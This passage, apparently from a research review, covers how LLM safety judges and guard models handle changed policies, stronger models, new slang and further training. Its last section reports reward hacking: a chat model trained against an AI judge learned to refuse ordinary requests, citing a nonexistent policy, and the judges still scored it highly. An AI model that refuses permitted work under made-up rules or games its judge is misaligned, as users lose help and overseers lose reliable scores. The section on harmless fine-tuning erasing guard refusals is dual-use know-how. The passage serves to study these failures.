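A simpler experiment helps explain why. When the team removed the policy from the prompt, accuracy under the usual policy changed by at most about 2 points. The judges had evidently learned a similar standard in training, so high agreement with human labels did not show that they were relying on the policy in the prompt. This is also a reason for caution about the small cross-rubric range of the financial judge trained by Lim and colleagues.

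Most judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with their training. Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, most scored above 95% on answers about sports and other harmless subjects, though Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse. The team then applied the sports policy to the multilingual prompts, none of which mentions sport, so every prompt should have counted as safe. Most judges got nearly all of them right, but Nemotron, the two Claude models and Tiny Aya (a small general model) were each wrong on more than 15%.

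Prompted frontier judges also failed, though some adapted much better than others. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the best at adapting to a new policy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst. Adaptability did not correlate significantly with accuracy under the usual policy, so developers have to test it separately. The newest frontier model in the experiment was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

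Alloula and colleagues also tried removing the idea of safety from the task by keeping the same definitions but asking the judges to sort prompts into "1" and "2" instead of "unsafe" and "safe". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to policies A and B. The next table shows the effect on accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the two classes and all judges, with chance at 50.

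| Test | Policy | Safe or unsafe | Class 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Usual | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| Multilingual prompts | A | 57.5 | 68.1 |
| Multilingual prompts | B | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Same prompts, with answers | Usual | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| Same prompts, with answers | A | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Same prompts, with answers | B | 68.4 | 49.4 |

Neutral labels removed the whole loss when the judges assessed prompts under policy A, which is good evidence that they had understood the definitions. But the labels helped little under policy B, and accuracy fell to chance when the judges assessed answers. A judge that changes more verdicts isn't necessarily following the policy better, because it can change the wrong ones.

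The loss of accuracy from a changed policy also varied. The team tested both policies on prompts and answers from the multilingual set, on prompts and answers from a smaller English set, and on 1,000 SORRY-Bench answers. With ordinary safety labels, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points in eight of these ten comparisons and rose by 1 or 2 points in the other two. (The SORRY-Bench versions of the policies were different, since that benchmark has its own categories.)

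Judges seem to react much more strongly to the policy they are given when they evaluate AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. This may be because models have a less settled standard for agents' actions than for familiar topics such as self-harm. Becoming more lenient overall may also be easier than treating two categories differently, as policy A requires.

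But these judges also changed verdicts when the policy was reworded with its meaning intact. According to the paper, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts came from such rewording in unambiguous cases. By contrast, when Alloula and colleagues reworded their judge prompt in three ways, most judges' accuracy hardly changed. Individual verdicts can change while accuracy stays similar, so the two findings may be compatible.

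A company with an unusual policy can run a small version of this test by picking a few dozen examples where its policy and a general one give different verdicts, then counting how many the judge labels correctly under the company's policy. A random sample of traffic would contain few such examples, so a judge that ignored the policy could still look accurate on it.

### Stronger models and unseen questions

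A trained judge learns from answers written by the models available when it was trained. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such judges handle answers from stronger models. They used competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions from fields such as law and psychology because a program can check those answers, but neither dataset tests safety.

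The judge reads two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and must pick the right one. The team sorted the models that wrote the answers into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained each of three open models as a judge twice, once on the weaker group's answers and once on the stronger group's. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the training data, and the team used the known correct answers to separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

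The table gives mathematics results for judges trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes correct evaluations more likely and wrong ones less likely. All figures are percentage-point differences in a form of accuracy that accounts for bias towards the first or second answer.

| Judge | Old judge: stronger answers compared with weaker | Stronger answers: gain from retraining | Weaker answers: effect of retraining |
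|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |

Across all three judges and three training methods, judges trained on weaker models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on stronger models' answers. Some of this drop probably occurs because the questions in the stronger models' test set are harder, rather than because the judges have aged. The team kept a question only if a model got it right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 attempts. This removed many hard questions from the weak models' sets and many easy ones from the strong models' sets.

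The gain from retraining is a better measure, because it compares two judges on the same test. Retraining helped in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Retraining on the stronger answers did little damage on the weaker ones, where the nine changes ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A developer can therefore usually replace the old judge with the new one and still compare older chat models, although the scores may shift slightly.

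For two of the three judges, continuing to train the old judge on new answers worked nearly as well as training a new one. On the stronger answers, the continued Ministral judge matched the newly trained one and the Mistral judge was 0.7 points behind, but the Llama judge was 3.3 points behind.

In many cases, unseen questions reduced judges' accuracy more than stronger answers did. When grading new answers, judges were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on questions from the training set in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. The largest judge usually lost the most accuracy. One explanation is that a larger judge remembers more about the training questions, such as the correct answers.

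This matters for the SORRY-Bench judge, which was trained on every request in its test set. Its accuracy was almost the same as GPT-4o's, so it would fall behind if it lost even a few points on new requests.

Singh and colleagues calculate these measures only for trained judges, so it's unclear whether a prompted frontier judge would lose as much. A prompted judge has no judging examples that could become outdated, but it may also have more trouble spotting stronger models' mistakes.

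Prompted judges' knowledge of language clearly goes out of date. Alloula and colleagues built an English set of 194 prompts containing slang or references that appeared after July 2024, close to when training data ended for many of the judges. Adding a human-written explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. Explanations taken from other prompts had no notable effect, so the benefit came from the information and not just from a longer prompt. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.09 for the general model gpt-oss 20B to a slight loss for Qwen3. With explanations, some older models performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes a short list of current slang an easy alternative to retraining.

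### Training a guard on harmless data

Retraining can also damage a judge. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (*When Safety Geometry Collapses*, 2026) used LoRA to train three existing guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They made three passes through the data, or about 190 weight updates. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that indicate a refusal.

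| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unclear outputs before | Unclear outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Granite Guardian stopped producing output the team could classify. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama Guard's rose from one to three, a change that chance could easily explain.

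The measure is a poor fit for guard models, which are meant to return a verdict, not to refuse. Before any extra training, Llama Guard 3 refused only one of the 20 harmful prompts, and 18 of its outputs were unclear. Llama Guard did much better as a classifier in the tests described earlier, so the keyword search must have missed many correct verdicts. Recall and false-alarm rates on labelled prompts would have shown how much worse the guards had become.

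Hossain and colleagues explain the damage by measuring the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. In a working guard, harmful and harmless prompts produce different patterns of activation. After the extra training, the distance between the average patterns for the two classes fell from 12.3 to 10.0 in Llama Guard, from 11.0 to 7.9 in WildGuard, and from 12.2 to exactly zero in Granite Guardian. The team concludes that some guards store the distinction in a few activation directions that new training easily overwrites.

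The zero could simply result from a technical fault in the training run. Granite Guardian's similarity to its original activations was also exactly zero on two separate measures. All of these results would follow if the trained model's activations were zero for every prompt. Repeating the run with another random seed or a lower learning rate would help to rule out a fault.

The choice of data also limits what the experiment can show. Alpaca trains a model to carry out instructions rather than judge them. A bank adapting a guard would normally train it on labelled financial examples in the guard's own format. FinGuard's average scores on general safety benchmarks didn't fall after training of that kind, although it started from a general model, not a guard. The experiment is therefore a warning against training a guard on unlabelled company documents or ordinary chat data, but it's weak evidence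 against adding well-labelled safety examples.

As a remedy, the team adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + λD

Here L_task is the usual loss on the new data. D measures how far the activations for a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts have moved from their original values, counting only the directions that best separate the two groups. The weight λ increases when the new task and the penalty pull the model in opposite directions. With the penalty, the refusal rate was 75% for Granite Guardian, 20% for WildGuard and 25% for Llama Guard. The main results compare only training with and without the penalty, so they don't show whether mixing labelled safety examples into the new data would work as well.

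A company that prompts a frontier model avoids this risk because it doesn't retrain the model, though the model's owner may change it. The risk also applies to general models. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which refusals by general chat models fell by about 55 points after training on harmless instructions.

### Using a judge to train another model

Developers also use judges to provide rewards when training chat models. The chat model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the chat model may learn to write answers that the judge overrates, a failure called reward hacking.

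Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind OpenRubrics, tested this with judges of general quality in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 on criteria that included helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The students, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 of these scores. Some students gave a score immediately, while others had learned from the teacher's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring.

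The team then used the student judges to train three small chat models. The reward was the expected score, so a judge that assigned a probability of 0.7 to a score of 8 and 0.3 to a score of 9 would produce a reward of 8.3. Throughout training, the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the chat models' answers to 1,000 new requests. If a chat model had improved by the teacher's standard, both the student's score and the teacher's would have risen.

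The table compares each judge's agreement with its teacher (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) with what happened when it supplied the rewards.

| Judge | Agreement with teacher | Teacher also gave high final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, score only | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned without the teacher's | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned from the teacher's | 89.3 | Yes |
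| Qwen3 4B, reasoning learned from the teacher's | 85.9 | Yes |

When chat models were trained with a score-only judge, its scores for them rose towards the maximum of 9, while the teacher's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request didn't prevent it either, although they gave the 14B judge the highest agreement in the table. The 4B judge had the lowest agreement, yet the chat models trained on its scores scored well with the teacher. Agreement on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform as a source of rewards.

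The better result was also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B chat model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it cited a nonexistent policy against such essays and praised its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b still gave such answers high scores. The team rewrote the teacher's instructions several times, but this didn't fix the problem.

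Larger prompted judges failed in the same way as the small ones. GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training, also overrated the model on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 scored it at 89.6%, against 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3, both far stronger models. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the model scored only 39.1%. But another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, also by misleading GPT-4.1. The other two chat models trained with the reasoning judges did less well on the benchmark, so the effect also depends on the chat model.

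A model trained with a safety judge could earn high scores even more easily, by learning to refuse everything, though the experiment didn't test safety judges. Under the SORRY-Bench rule, refusing every request would earn a perfect safety score, and the judge would be right each time. A developer who uses a safety judge for rewards therefore needs a separate measure of helpfulness, and someone has to read a sample of the answers. In this experiment, reading the answers revealed a problem that didn't show up in either the training judge's or the teacher's scores.
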